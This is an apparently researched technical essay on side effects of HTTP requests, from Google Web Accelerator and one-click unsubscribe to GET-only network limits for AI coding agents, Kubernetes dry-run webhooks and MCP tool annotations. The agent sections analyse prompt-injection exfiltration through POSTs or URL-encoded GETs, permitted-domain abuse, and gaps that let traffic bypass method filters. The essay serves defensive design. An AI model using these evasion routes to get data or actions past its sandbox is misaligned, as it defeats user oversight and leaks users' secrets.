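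The damage seems to have been milder this time, though again nobody published a count. ifelse (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, reminded the list that WordPress itself deleted posts through GET requests. Bainbridge (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, replied that the program did not fetch links like `index.php?action=delete&id=123`. Bicking first wrote that Google had made things worse, but conceded in the comments that skipping such links might be enough. This may not have been an improvement, since Mayer had described the same rule in May.

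When a colleague asked whether WordPress should comply with HTTP, Prodoehl (2005) replied in *Google Web Accelerator* that it should, because the project advertised its attention to web standards.

It is unclear whether the label ever came back. A July 2008 forum post on WebmasterWorld (2008) quotes Google's advice to refuse requests with an `x-moz: prefetch` header, and its writer adds that this might not work. Andrews had complained in 2005 that Google's help page was out of date. Google discontinued the program in October 2008.

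### Moving the delete button

37signals changed Backpack to use POST on 6 May, the day after it found the problem. Heinemeier Hansson announced the change on 7 May in dhh.dk's *Google*, and said that the next version of Rails would let developers make an ordinary-looking link send a POST, using JavaScript or some other means. Developers would then have no reason to choose GET for convenience.

Tom Moertel, a programmer who commented on both of Heinemeier Hansson's posts, preferred a plain form with a single button. The form needs no JavaScript, and Moertel thought a dangerous action shouldn't look as inviting as an everyday link. Web forms can send only GET and POST requests, so later versions of Rails send a deletion as a POST with a hidden field naming DELETE, and the framework treats the request as a DELETE.

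Changing the link does not fully fix the problem, because the server may still accept a GET request at the old address. A commenter on Jason's post described a common add-on for the Fusebox framework that treated values in a link as if they had come from a form. With that add-on, a developer could write a careful form and still let anyone trigger the deletion by putting the same values in a URL.

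*Preventing Google Web Accelerator from prefetching* (Hindle, 2005) offered developers who used Django, another web framework, a filter that refused requests labelled as prefetches. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, one of Django's creators, replied that blocking the accelerator was the wrong idea, and that an application that changed data on a GET was broken. He pointed to functions already in Django that check a request's method before running the code behind an address. With one of these in place, a GET to the "delete" address returns an error and deletes nothing. The check enforces the correct method, but the developer still has to remember to add it to every address that changes data.

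POST does not stop attackers, as Willison learned on the same evening in May. A hostile page can submit a hidden form as easily as it can include a link, so sites also need to check that each form came from their own pages. The move to POST did stop ordinary link-following programs, which had caused the trouble in May.

### What browsers prefetch now

Prefetching has survived, mostly in the form that Bicking and Nottingham preferred, in which the site takes part in the decision. A developer can mark a link for early fetching. Chrome also supports speculation rules, which let a page tell the browser which links to fetch or fully load in advance. The usual advice is to exclude addresses that sign the user out, add an item to a cart, send a text message or use up a limited number of free articles. Chrome labels these requests with a `Sec-Purpose: prefetch` header, so a server can refuse them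 or postpone a side effect until the user opens the page.

WordPress began prefetching links by default in version 6.8, released in April 2025. It does not prefetch for logged-in visitors, and on sites with pretty permalinks it also skips links with query strings. These exclusions cover both situations in which Google Web Accelerator caused problems in 2005.

One commenter in Hindle's thread had similarly suggested that Google's program never prefetch a page if the request would carry a cookie or a login. That would have made prefetching less useful, but it would have protected Backpack's users without anybody having to guess which links were dangerous, because a request without a login could not have deleted their pages.

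### Mail scanners that unsubscribe people

Email has the same problem. Bulk mail often carries a `List-Unsubscribe` header containing a web address that identifies the recipient, so anyone who opens it can take that person off the list without a password. CSA's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), guidance from a certification body for bulk senders, explains that anti-spam software opens links to check them for malicious content, and so may unsubscribe people who never asked for it.

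*Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (RFC 8058; Levine and Herkula, 2017), the standard that addresses this problem, explains that a sender has no mechanical way to tell a scanner's request from a person's. It does not estimate how many people scanners have unsubscribed. An early draft, *Signalling one-click functionality for list email headers* (IETF), called the scanners' conduct "unintended malicious behavior". The final text drops the phrase, which wrongly blamed the scanners. Under HTTP's rules, a sender who unsubscribes someone in response to a GET has caused the loss.

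Senders were already using a page with a confirmation button as a defence. Pressing the button sends a separate request to the server, so this works where Backpack's "Are you sure?" failed. A scanner that opens the address gets only the page with the button, and the subscription doesn't change.

But with the extra step, some people find unsubscribing tedious and report the mail as junk instead, and mail providers then treat the sender's other messages worse. When a provider wants to unsubscribe a user who has pressed "report junk", or to clear out an abandoned mailbox, nobody is there to press the sender's button, so the provider's software would have to work out how to complete the confirmation page.

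Under RFC 8058, the same unsubscribe address responds differently to GET and POST. The sender adds a second header, `List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`, to declare that the address accepts one-click requests. A GET still returns the confirmation page. When a mail provider sends a POST containing `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`, the unsubscription is completed at once.

Several of the standard's rules limit what such a POST can do if misused. The request must not carry cookies or any other login credentials, so, unlike the accelerator's requests, it can't use the user's wider permissions. Its content is one fixed phrase, so an attacker can't use it to submit arbitrary forms on other sites. The address should contain an identifier that is hard to forge, because otherwise a spammer could put a rival's unsubscribe links into junk mail, and recipients' complaints would unsubscribe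 them from the rival's list. The sender must also sign both headers, and a provider shouldn't offer one-click unsubscribing on a message without that signature.

The server must not redirect the request either, because many browsers have turned a redirected POST into a GET. The request would then be declared harmless, and the unsubscription might never happen.

This works only as long as scanners open links with GET and don't send POST requests. A scanner could still send the POST, and anyone who has the message can unsubscribe its recipient. The standard forbids mail providers from sending the POST without the user's consent, but it doesn't specify how or when they should get that consent.

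## Limiting an agent to GET requests

RFC 8058 relies on mail scanners to send only GET requests. Some products for running AI agents can similarly restrict an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, three of HTTP's safe methods.

One of these products is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version lets a project's setup scripts use the internet freely, then blocks access by default while the agent works. A user can turn access on and allow the agent to reach a list of sites the user chooses, a preset of about 70 domains for downloading software, or the whole internet. The user can separately limit the agent to the three methods, and Codex then blocks all others, including POST and DELETE.

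Codex also runs on a user's own computer, and *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode there that allows the same three methods. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, blocks every outgoing connection that the user hasn't permitted. In NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, the user gives one program read-only access to GitHub's API. The program can fetch data with a GET, but it gets a 403 error when it tries to create an issue with a POST. NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product, lets users set each outside service to "read", which allows only GET, or "read-write".

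Other companies describe controls on which sites an agent can reach, not which HTTP methods it can use. By default, GitHub limits its Copilot cloud agent to a list of permitted sites. Cursor gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets users restrict the domains.

Encryption hides a request's method, so OpenShell's proxy, which relays the agent's traffic, decrypts each request and checks it before passing it on. Codex's limited mode turns off SOCKS5, a general protocol for relaying connections, because its proxy can't inspect the requests sent that way. A method filter guarantees that the agent sends only requests whose methods HTTP defines as safe.

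### What the setting should prevent

OpenAI lists four risks of giving an agent internet access: prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in something it reads; leaks of code or secrets; malicious or vulnerable software; and content with licence restrictions. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report tells the agent to run a script. The script sends the project's latest commit to an attacker's server in a POST request. With the method limit on, Codex would block that request.

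The limit does very little about the other three risks, because the bug report arrives by GET, as do malicious packages and restrictively licensed code. In June 2025, Willison called OpenAI's approach sensible because internet access was off by default and users could list permitted sites.

Another use of the limit is to stop the agent from changing things on the sites it can reach. NVIDIA's tutorial concludes that an agent with read-only access can read code from GitHub but can't create issues, push commits or modify anything. That is probably true of GitHub's API, but not of every site.

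### GET requests that change something

In 2005, Backpack deleted pages in response to a GET, and some sites still accept as a GET a request they normally receive as a POST. Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, measured how often this happens. They visited 10,000 popular sites without logging in, recorded the POST requests that the pages sent, and resent each one as a GET with its data in the URL. A GET counted as a match if its response was equivalent to the POST's and a GET without the data did not get the same result. The second condition excluded pages that return the same thing whatever the data.

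Of the 14,244 requests they could resend, 1,228 (8.6%) matched. These came from 407 sites, 4.1% of all the sites they visited and 14.9% of those with a request to resend. They checked 30 of the matches by hand, and all 30 were correct.

A match doesn't necessarily mean that a GET changed data, because searches can match as easily as purchases. Searching or filtering was the most common type of match, at 31%. The crawler also avoided buttons and addresses that suggested deleting something or signing out, and it didn't reach pages behind a login, where Backpack's "delete" links were. So the study probably misses many of the requests that are most important for a safeguard to catch.

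The result still matters for a method filter, because an agent whose POST is blocked could send the same data as a GET, either to finish its task or to follow an injected instruction. At least one such request would have gone through on about one in seven of the sites where Golinelli and colleagues could test this.

Whether a GET-only limit works depends partly on how the developer built the site. A plain PHP script answers any method unless the developer adds a check, and PHP's `$_REQUEST` variable merges data from the URL with data from the request body. In Laravel, Flask and Rails, a URL accepts both GET and POST only if the developer sets it up that way. Software in front of a site, such as the web server Nginx, can also be set to change the method before passing a request on, so the application can receive a different method from the one the filter checked.

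Sites may also protect GET requests less carefully than POST requests. To block forged requests from other pages, many sites put a secret token in their own forms and refuse a POST without it. Golinelli and colleagues tested 115 of the matches that seemed to include such a token. In seven cases, on two sites, the site refused a POST with a missing or altered token but accepted the equivalent GET. In another 78, the site accepted a bad token with either method, and it refused a GET because of the token in only one case. They did not check whether the seven GET requests changed any data. If any did, a GET-only filter would block the protected POST but allow the unprotected GET.

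### A "get" permission that allowed commands

Kubernetes has a permission that looked read-only because it was based on GET. On each machine in a cluster, a program called the kubelet starts and supervises containers, the isolated environments in which applications run. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* explains that the kubelet uses a request's HTTP method to determine which permission it needs, such as "get" for a GET and "create" for a POST. Each permission also names a part of the kubelet's interface, and "nodes/proxy" covers nearly all of it, from health checks to running commands inside containers.

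On 1 November 2025, Helton, a security researcher, reported to the Kubernetes project that a tool with "get" permission on nodes/proxy could run commands in any container on the machines it could reach. Administrators often gave monitoring tools this permission, which seemed to allow only reading. The tools could run commands over WebSocket, a protocol that lets both sides keep sending messages over one connection. A WebSocket connection always opens with a GET. The kubelet checked the permission for that GET but did not check for "create" before running a command.

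The Kubernetes Security Team replied on 23 January 2026 that this was "working as intended" and would not get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It argued that requiring both permissions would be brittle and need coordinated changes in two components. The team preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so they would no longer need nodes/proxy.

Helton published the finding three days later, with a list of 69 Helm charts (installation packages for Kubernetes) that mention the permission, though some need it only when certain options are on. He objected that Kubernetes had recently fixed the same mistake elsewhere by requiring the "create" permission regardless of the HTTP method. This objection is strong because the project had evidently found a second check workable there.

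In April, Kubernetes (2026) confirmed the risk and announced that the narrower permissions were ready for general use in version 1.36. A monitoring tool can now read a machine's metrics without being able to run anything. But existing nodes/proxy grants still work, so clusters that keep them are still exposed. The Kubernetes documentation now warns that "get" on nodes/proxy is not a read-only permission.

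A filter that limits an agent to GET requests could fail if it lets a GET open a WebSocket and then stops checking what the agent sends. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, OpenShell's "read-only" setting for WebSocket allows the opening handshake but not the text messages that follow. The proxy also relays binary messages, and the reference describes no rule for blocking them, so it is unclear whether "read-only" stops those too.

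### Leaking data in an address

A GET can do harm even if the server follows the HTTP standard. An attacker who can't get an agent to send a POST can ask it to fetch a URL that contains the stolen data. The attacker's server logs the URL, and the attacker reads the data from the log. The leak happens through logging, which is usually the first thing people exempt from a list of side effects.

An address can hold a lot of data. Golinelli and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 bytes for the data they moved into an address, and only 465 of the 21,280 POST requests they recorded exceeded it. In a common text encoding, 8,192 bytes can hold about 6,000 bytes of a file, which is more than enough for a password or an access key. A megabyte of source code would take about 170 requests. Some servers accept only shorter addresses, but an attacker can choose a server that accepts long ones.

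A safeguard could inspect the addresses. OpenShell's rules can match the parameters in an address as well as the method and path, so a user could permit only the expected values. This works for an API with a few known parameters, but not for a search box, which has to accept any text, including a password.

Controlling the destination is more practical, and it is why GitHub restricts Copilot's internet access. If the agent can reach only permitted sites, the attacker has to find a way to read requests sent to one of them. This may not be hard if the list is too broad. OpenAI's preset includes `azure.com`, and Microsoft rents out servers with addresses under that domain. If the entry covers subdomains, an attacker could rent a server with a permitted address. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents the local version of Codex, warns that site rules do not establish whether a permitted site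 is trustworthy.

### Reads that travel as POST

Allowing only GET requests also blocks harmless ones. About 24% of the POST requests that Golinelli and colleagues recorded appeared to be for searching or filtering, judging by words in their URLs and data, which made this the largest category.

Some APIs require POST even for reading data. In GraphQL, a language for requesting data from an API, a "query" reads data and a "mutation" changes it. The draft standard for GraphQL over HTTP requires servers to accept queries by POST and makes GET optional, so an agent limited to GET can't read anything from a server that supports only POST. Amazon's DynamoDB database accepts both `GetItem` and `DeleteItem` as POST requests, with the operation named in a header.

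Git also uses POST for both fetching and pushing code. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* gives a policy that distinguishes them by the end of the address, `git-upload-pack` for a fetch and `git-receive-pack` for a push. The names describe what the server does, so a user who guessed from them could easily permit the wrong one.

A filter can allow these reads if it uses more information about each service than the request method. For GraphQL, OpenShell's "read-only" setting reads the body of each request, permitting queries and blocking mutations. Some clients send only a short code that stands for a query stored on the server. OpenShell refuses these requests by default because the code doesn't show what the query does, but a user can register what particular codes mean. NVIDIA's NemoClaw makes a narrower exception. For one service that runs AI models, it allows POST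 requests only to the address used to send a prompt to a model.

These exceptions take work, and each one relies on someone knowing what the service does with a request. The QUERY method would make many of them unnecessary, but the Codex and OpenShell settings currently block it because they allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

### Calls outside the filter

When an AI application calls a tool on an MCP server over HTTP, it always sends a POST with the tool's name in the body, so the HTTP method doesn't show whether the tool has side effects. A filter that checks only the method must therefore either allow both Profound's `get_project` and `delete_project_task` or block both.

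The filter may not cover MCP calls. OpenAI says the permission profiles in local Codex apply to commands the agent runs on the user's machine, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser control have their own controls. If a user limited those commands to GET, the agent could still delete a task through an MCP server. The server would send its own requests to the project tracker, using its own login and whatever HTTP method the deletion required.

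A policy can also leave gaps for ordinary commands. NVIDIA describes OpenShell's default policy as read-only for GitHub, but the default rules for installing Python packages also let Python reach GitHub's API. These rules, which the GitHub tutorial reproduces, don't specify a protocol, so according to the schema the proxy passes the traffic through without inspecting requests. A Python script in the sandbox could apparently send GitHub a POST or DELETE request, and GitHub would accept it if the script had a suitable access token.

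### What the limit does bound

If every server the agent can reach follows the HTTP standard, and all the agent's traffic goes through the filter, the agent can't ask any server to create, change or delete anything, even if an attacker's instructions control it completely. This guarantee is strong because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Servers may still make changes of their own.

A list of permitted sites makes the method limit more reliable, because a user can reasonably check that ten sites follow the standard but not that the whole web does. The list also blocks most leaks through URLs. The method limit, in turn, blocks some leaks that the list allows. GitHub is on OpenAI's preset list, so with only a site list, an injected instruction could make the agent publish a secret in a public issue there.

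| What the agent might do | Method limit | Site list |
|---|---|---|
| POST a secret to an attacker's server | blocks | blocks |
| Put a secret in the address of a GET to an attacker's server | allows | blocks |
| Publish a secret in a public issue on a permitted site | blocks | allows |
| Delete a file on a permitted site with a DELETE | blocks | allows |
| Follow a "delete" link that works by GET on a permitted site | allows | allows |
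| Download a malicious package from a permitted site | allows | allows |

If a site has "delete" links that work by GET, the user can take it off the list or let the agent visit it only while logged out.

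## The sideEffects field on Kubernetes admission webhooks

A GET-only limit would also block one of the best ways to check a change before making it. In Kubernetes, a client can send a create, update or delete request as a dry run, which the cluster processes like a real request but doesn't save. Dry runs use the same methods as real requests (POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE) and differ only in having `dryRun=All` in the URL.

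An agent could send a dry run first so that a safeguard could inspect the result before allowing the real request. But the cluster calls outside services while processing a request, and a service that writes to a database or sends an email might do so during the dry run too. Kubernetes therefore requires whoever registers an outside service to declare whether it has side effects, and refuses a dry run that would call a service without a suitable declaration.

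### How a change reaches a cluster

Suppose an agent wants to create a Deployment, an object that tells Kubernetes to keep a certain number of copies of an application running.

1. The agent's software sends a POST describing the Deployment to the API server, the program that receives requests to the cluster.
2. The API server checks who sent the request and whether that account may create Deployments.
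3. It calls the mutating admission webhooks registered for such requests. Each can change the object, for example by adding a label.
4. It checks that the result is a valid Deployment.
5. It calls the validating admission webhooks, which can accept or reject the object but not change it.
6. If nothing has rejected the object, the API server saves it in the cluster's database.
7. Controllers, which are programs that watch the saved objects, notice the new Deployment and start its containers.

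An admission webhook is an outside service that the API server calls before it accepts a change. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* lists typical uses for admission checks, such as refusing containers that run as root or requiring a label that names the responsible team. The API server sends the webhook a POST containing the object, the operation and the account name, and by default waits up to ten seconds for an answer. Whoever registers the webhook chooses whether a request that gets no answer fails closed (the API server refuses it) or fails open (it goes ahead). Every call is a POST, as with MCP tool calls, so the HTTP method does not show whether the call has side effects.

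Most webhooks work only on what the API server sends them, but some also make changes elsewhere, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. For example, a webhook might add every new Deployment to a company's inventory. It does this before the API server saves the Deployment, so if a later webhook rejects the Deployment or the server loses power, the inventory could list something that doesn't exist.

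Kubernetes therefore requires any webhook with side effects to also have a reconciliation process, which regularly compares the outside data with the actual cluster and corrects the differences. In the inventory example, it would remove entries for Deployments that were never saved. Reconciliation cannot undo some side effects, such as a sent email.

### The dry run and the flag

According to *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes' dry run, a dry run should show whether a request would succeed and what the result would be. The API server runs the usual steps but doesn't save the object, and returns a response as close as possible to the real one. A dry run that tries to create an object whose name is already taken gets the same error as a real request. The server leaves a new object's unique ID and any randomly generated name empty, because the real request would produce different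 ones.

The server accepts only `All` as a value for `dryRun`, so an agent that mistakenly writes `dryRun=true` gets an error instead of making a real change. `kubectl`, the standard command-line program, has two kinds of dry run. With `--dry-run=client`, it only prints the object it would have sent, so no webhook receives it. An agent using dry run as a safeguard needs `--dry-run=server`, which has been stable since version 1.18.

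The designers treated the API server's own admission checks differently from outside webhooks. One of the built-in checks, ResourceQuota, reduces the remaining quota as each request arrives. Kubernetes' developers could read that code and change it to handle dry runs correctly, but they couldn't do this for webhooks that other people had written. For those, the design has two parts:

- The API server includes `dryRun: true` in what it sends to the webhook, so that the webhook can skip its side effects.
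- Whoever registers the webhook declares in advance whether it can handle dry runs. If not, the API server refuses any dry run that would call it, with a 400 ("bad request") error.

The flag also keeps people who run many dry runs from flooding reconciliation processes with work. But it has no effect on a webhook whose developer ignores it.

### The four values

The original design made the declaration a yes/no field called `dryRunnable` that defaulted to "no". Kubernetes released it as `sideEffects`, with the four values that Red Hat's *Webhook APIs* defines.

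| Value | Declaration | Dry run that would call the webhook |
|---|---|---|
| `Unknown` | Nothing is known about side effects | refused |
| `Some` | Calls may have side effects | refused |
| `None` | Calls have no side effects | allowed |
| `NoneOnDryRun` | Real calls may have side effects, but the webhook suppresses them in a dry run | allowed |

The API server uses the field only for dry runs. For a real request, it calls a webhook marked `Some` the same way as one marked `None`. In practice, the four values therefore still work as a yes-or-no setting, as in the original design.

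The two permitted values give a safeguard very different guarantees. If `None` is true, the webhook adds nothing to what any request can affect. If `NoneOnDryRun` is true, the webhook has no side effects in a dry run, but under the containment test a real request could still make it do anything.

Neither value covers idempotence, which Kubernetes' *KEP-492* (2019), the plan for making admission webhooks a stable feature, describes as a separate property. A mutating webhook must be able to process an object it has already changed, because the API server may call it again if another webhook changes the object afterwards. If the webhook also writes an inventory entry on each call, one request could produce two entries. Kubernetes recommends using validating webhooks for side effects, since they run after all the changes.

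### Why v1 accepts only two values

In v1beta1, the earlier version of the registration format, the field was optional and defaulted to `Unknown`. If a webhook's owner omitted it, dry runs that would call the webhook therefore failed.

In v1, the field is required and has no default. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes 1.22 deprecated APIs* lists `None` and `NoneOnDryRun` as the only permitted values. Kubernetes introduced v1 in version 1.16 and stopped serving v1beta1 in version 1.22, so anyone registering a webhook now must declare that dry runs are safe. Webhooks registered earlier remain in the cluster's database, and some may still be marked `Unknown`.

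The project had planned a similar change from the start. Under KEP-576, the yes/no field would default to "yes" in v1 and disappear in v2, after which the API server would assume that every webhook supported dry runs. The released v1 is better than that plan because webhook owners have to declare dry-run support explicitly. The draft of v1 in KEP-492 still allowed all four values, so the project must have removed `Unknown` and `Some` later.

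The restriction means that a newly installed webhook can't disable dry runs for the rest of the cluster. But it also removes the option to declare `Unknown`, so someone who has inherited a webhook and doesn't know what it does has to guess, keep it out of the cluster or read the code. This was probably a good trade for people previewing their own changes, since most webhooks are harmless. When a dry run is used as a safeguard, however, refusing it would be better than relying on a guess that looks the same as a careful answer.

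### One dry run, three webhooks

Suppose that three webhooks apply to new Deployments in a cluster:

- `team-label` is a mutating webhook that adds a label naming the responsible team. Its owner declared `None`.
- `inventory` is a validating webhook that records each Deployment in a company database. Its owner declared `NoneOnDryRun`.
- `cost-check` is a validating webhook that someone registered years ago through v1beta1 without filling in the field, so it is marked `Unknown`.

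The agent sends a POST with `dryRun=All` to create a Deployment. The API server calls `team-label`, which adds its label. It doesn't call `cost-check`, and the agent gets an error naming that webhook. The API server may already have called `inventory`, because it runs validating webhooks in parallel.

The owner of `cost-check` then reads its code, finds that it only compares the requested memory with a limit, and changes its declaration to `None`. The agent tries again.

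1. `team-label` adds the label as before.
2. `inventory` receives the labelled Deployment with `dryRun: true`, skips its database entry and accepts the object.
3. `cost-check` finds that the memory is within the limit and accepts it too.
4. The API server returns the Deployment, including the label, and saves nothing.

The safeguard can now show the user the exact object that the cluster would save, including a change that the agent didn't ask for.

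Suppose the developer of `inventory` forgot to check the flag. The agent gets the same response, but the company's database now lists a Deployment that doesn't exist. If the webhook has a reconciliation process, that process will eventually remove the entry, but it can't recall any email the webhook has sent to the finance department about the new Deployment.

If `team-label` had falsely declared `None`, its side effects would have occurred on the first attempt, even though that attempt ended in an error. A refused dry run can therefore still have side effects.

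The result depends on every webhook that applies to the request. If ten apply, and each declaration independently has a 1% chance of being false, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false.

### What happens to owners who declare nothing

Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, publishes a program called an operator that installs and manages its software in a Kubernetes cluster. In the forum thread *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of the operator got the error `admission webhook "elastic-es-validation-v1.k8s.elastic.co" does not support dry run`. All nine of the operator's webhooks had `sideEffects` set to `Unknown`.

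A reply in the thread explained that Elastic's Helm chart, one of two ways to install the operator, set `sideEffects` correctly. The other way was a single configuration file that also had to work on older versions of Kubernetes, which didn't have the field, so Elastic had left it out. The reply advised users of that file to set the value by hand.

This was good advice, but an administrator can restore dry runs by changing one word, without changing the webhook or knowing what it does. Kubernetes always acts on a missing declaration, whereas an application can ignore MCP's cautious defaults. An owner who admits not knowing a webhook's side effects gets complaints immediately, and declaring `None` ends them even if the declaration is false.

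In September 2020, Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes called OpenShift, received a similar complaint. The bug report described a test build in which a dry run for a simple Pod (a group of one or more containers) always failed, though it had worked in the previous version. The new version registered an Amazon webhook, `pod-identity-webhook`, that didn't support dry runs. The reporter confirmed a fix in a build made three days after the faulty one.

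Earlier that year, Koski reported in *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* that a webhook created by Juju, Canonical's deployment tool, kept the networking software Istio from finishing its setup. Koski thought dry-run support would solve the problem. Someone tried to reproduce the fault and couldn't, but Canonical rated the bug highly important and released a fix.

### Declaring None without deciding to

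Kopf, a Python framework for writing operators, lets developers write a webhook as an ordinary function. According to Kopf's *Admission control*, the function's `side_effects` option defaults to `False`, meaning that the webhook has no side effects. If the developer lets Kopf register the webhook in the cluster, this default becomes the webhook's declaration, even if the developer has never heard of `side_effects`. The API server can't distinguish the default from a deliberate choice.

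Defaulting to `True` would not solve this, because `True` declares that the webhook suppresses its side effects in a dry run, and a developer who hasn't heard of the option probably hasn't written code to do that. Kopf could instead make the option compulsory, so that the developer, who knows the code, would have to make the declaration v1 requires.

Sample code also spreads `None`. Before v1beta1 was removed, the migration instructions in *Operator projects using the removed APIs in k8s 1.22 requires changes* had operator developers add the newly required settings to their webhooks, with an example line that already contained `sideEffects=None`. Several sample registrations in Kubernetes' own documentation use the same value. Copying it is usually harmless because most webhooks only examine the object, but a copied value doesn't show that anyone checked the webhook for side effects.

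There seem to be no well-known public reports of a webhook whose `None` declaration turned out to be false. The bug reports about this field concern blocked dry runs. This is only weak evidence that the declarations are true, because people notice a blocked dry run at once, as they do a needless prompt. A false `None` may leave only an extra database row, which a reconciliation process may remove before anyone sees it. Kubernetes doesn't compare a webhook's behaviour with its declaration, and the webhook may run outside the cluster.

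An administrator can't use another webhook to vet `sideEffects` declarations. Kubernetes never calls webhooks for changes to webhook registrations, because a faulty webhook could otherwise prevent anyone from removing it.

Even so, an administrator has better grounds for trusting these declarations than an AI application has for trusting an unfamiliar tool. Kubernetes describes admission webhooks as essentially part of the cluster's control plane, the software that runs the cluster, and installing one usually requires administrator permissions. A malicious webhook could do far worse than misstate its side effects. For example, it could check the `dryRun` flag, return a harmless object in the preview and add its own container to the real one.

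### What a dry run leaves out

Even if every declaration is true, a dry run shows only what the API server would save. Containers start, stop and disappear because of what controllers do afterwards, at step 7, which a dry run never reaches. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from Knative, a project that runs web applications on Kubernetes, warns that during a dry run controllers don't act, no Pods start and the cluster doesn't contact external systems. An agent could misspell the name of a container image, pass the dry run and then create a Deployment that can never start.

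Deletions are more dangerous. Deleting a Deployment normally leads a controller to delete its Pods in the background, and deleting a namespace, a named section of a cluster, removes everything in it. The dry run returns information about the Deployment or the namespace but doesn't list what else would be deleted, so a safeguard that judged the deletion by the size of the response would badly underestimate how much it would remove.

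Some controllers do things with no obvious connection to the request. Kyverno, a program for enforcing policies in a cluster, can create new objects when someone changes an existing one. Alauda's *Use Kyverno Generate Rules* describes a setup in which a change to one ConfigMap, an object that holds settings, makes Kyverno create a notification message, which a separate service then sends as an email. An agent that tested a change to that ConfigMap with a dry run would see the new settings but nothing about the email.

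Kyverno can also keep the two objects synchronised. According to Kyverno's *Generate Rules*, deleting the object that triggered the rule then deletes the generated object too. If the generated object blocks network traffic, deleting the trigger could open up part of the network, and a dry run of the deletion would not show this.

KubeVision's *Dry-Run Preview*, the manual for a Kubernetes dashboard, overstates this by telling users that the preview is "exactly what would happen". The preview does show the object that would be saved, at least if no other user changes the cluster before the real request, but it omits everything the controllers do next. A safeguard that shows a user the preview should label it as a preview of the saved object and separately look up the controllers and Kyverno rules that would respond to that object.

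A dry run also requires the same permissions as the real request, so an agent's permissions don't prevent it from leaving out `dryRun=All` and creating the Deployment it was meant to preview. A safeguard that requires a preview should send the dry run itself or check each request's URL for `dryRun=All`.

### Policies that have no way to write

Kubernetes offers validating admission policies as an alternative to validating webhooks, and they need no `sideEffects` field. An administrator writes a rule in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions, and the API server evaluates it. For example, `object.spec.replicas <= 5` limits a Deployment to five copies. The tutorial *Admission webhooks* presents these policies as the modern alternative to running a webhook. They have been generally available since version 1.30.

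A CEL expression can read the object, its earlier version, the details of the request and the permissions of the account that sent it. It produces a value, such as true or false. The language has no command for saving a file, changing an object or sending a request to another machine, so a rule can't have a side effect on an outside system. The language enforces this even if the rule's author is ignorant or malicious. A cluster that uses only built-in checks and CEL policies can run dry runs without relying on anyone's declaration.

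CEL can't replace a webhook that asks an outside scanner whether an image has known vulnerabilities, or the company's inventory webhook, whose purpose is to write to another system. But it can replace webhooks that only examine the object, which leaves administrators fewer declarations to check by hand.

CEL policies could also solve the permissions problem. The request details that an expression can read include the account name and the `dryRun` flag, so an administrator could write a policy like this for an account called `agent`:

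`request.userInfo.username != "agent" || request.dryRun`

If the policy covers every kind of change, the API server refuses any change from that account unless it is a dry run. The agent can then preview changes freely, and the safeguard sends the approved ones from a different account. This works only if the agent cannot edit the policy or reach the cluster without going through the API server. The agent's previews would still reach any remaining webhooks, so a webhook that falsely declares `None` could do harm.

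## What MCP tool annotations say and why they are only hints

MCP tool annotations are flags that describe a server's tools, and MCP treats all of them as hints. The server's developer supplies both the tools and the flags, and a user may have found the server in a public directory an hour ago. A Kubernetes administrator, by contrast, usually knows whose webhooks run in the cluster.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how a host calls a server's tool:

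1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its tools. Each has a name, a schema for its arguments and usually a description. Annotations are optional.
3. The host passes the tools to the model, which picks one and fills in the arguments.
4. The host decides whether to ask the user.
5. The host sends a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

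The hints are for step 4. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that hosts ask for confirmation of "sensitive operations". It doesn't define which operations are sensitive, so the host needs another way to identify them.

### The four hints

The hints first appeared in the 26 March 2025 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the 28 July 2026 revision, lists no changes to them. The wording below is from Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for the official Python library that the maintainers generate from that revision's schema.

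| Hint | What the supplier declares | If omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | If true, the tool "does not modify its environment" | false |
| `destructiveHint` | If true, the tool "may perform destructive updates to its environment". If false, it "performs only additive updates" | true |
| `idempotentHint` | If true, repeating a call with the same arguments "will have no additional effect on its environment" | false |
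| `openWorldHint` | If true, the tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities. If false, its "domain of interaction is closed" | true |

A fifth annotation, `title`, is only a display name.

The schema doesn't define "environment", so a developer has to decide whether it includes, for example, a usage history on the server's own disk. "External" is also unclear, since according to the Model Context Protocol Blog it might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

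Two of the hints, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`, mean something only if `readOnlyHint` is false. Four yes-or-no hints could be combined in 16 ways, but this rule leaves ten: two for read-only tools (open or closed world) and eight for tools that write. Model Context Protocol's *Add documentation for tool annotations*, from 2025, annotates four example tools:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
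|---|---|---|---|---|
| `calculate_sum` | true | not applicable | not applicable | false |
| `web_search` | true | not applicable | not applicable | true |
| `create_record` | false | false | false | false |
| `delete_file` | false | true | true | false |

`calculate_sum` is the only one of the four that a host could safely run without thinking about it.

`web_search` changes nothing, but it sends the search terms to another company. An agent that follows an injected instruction could put a password in those terms, just as it could put one in the URL of a GET request. The only annotation that signals this risk is `openWorldHint`. Dumbris points out in *MCP Tool Annotations* that this hint doesn't distinguish between a tool that brings in untrusted text and one that sends data out.

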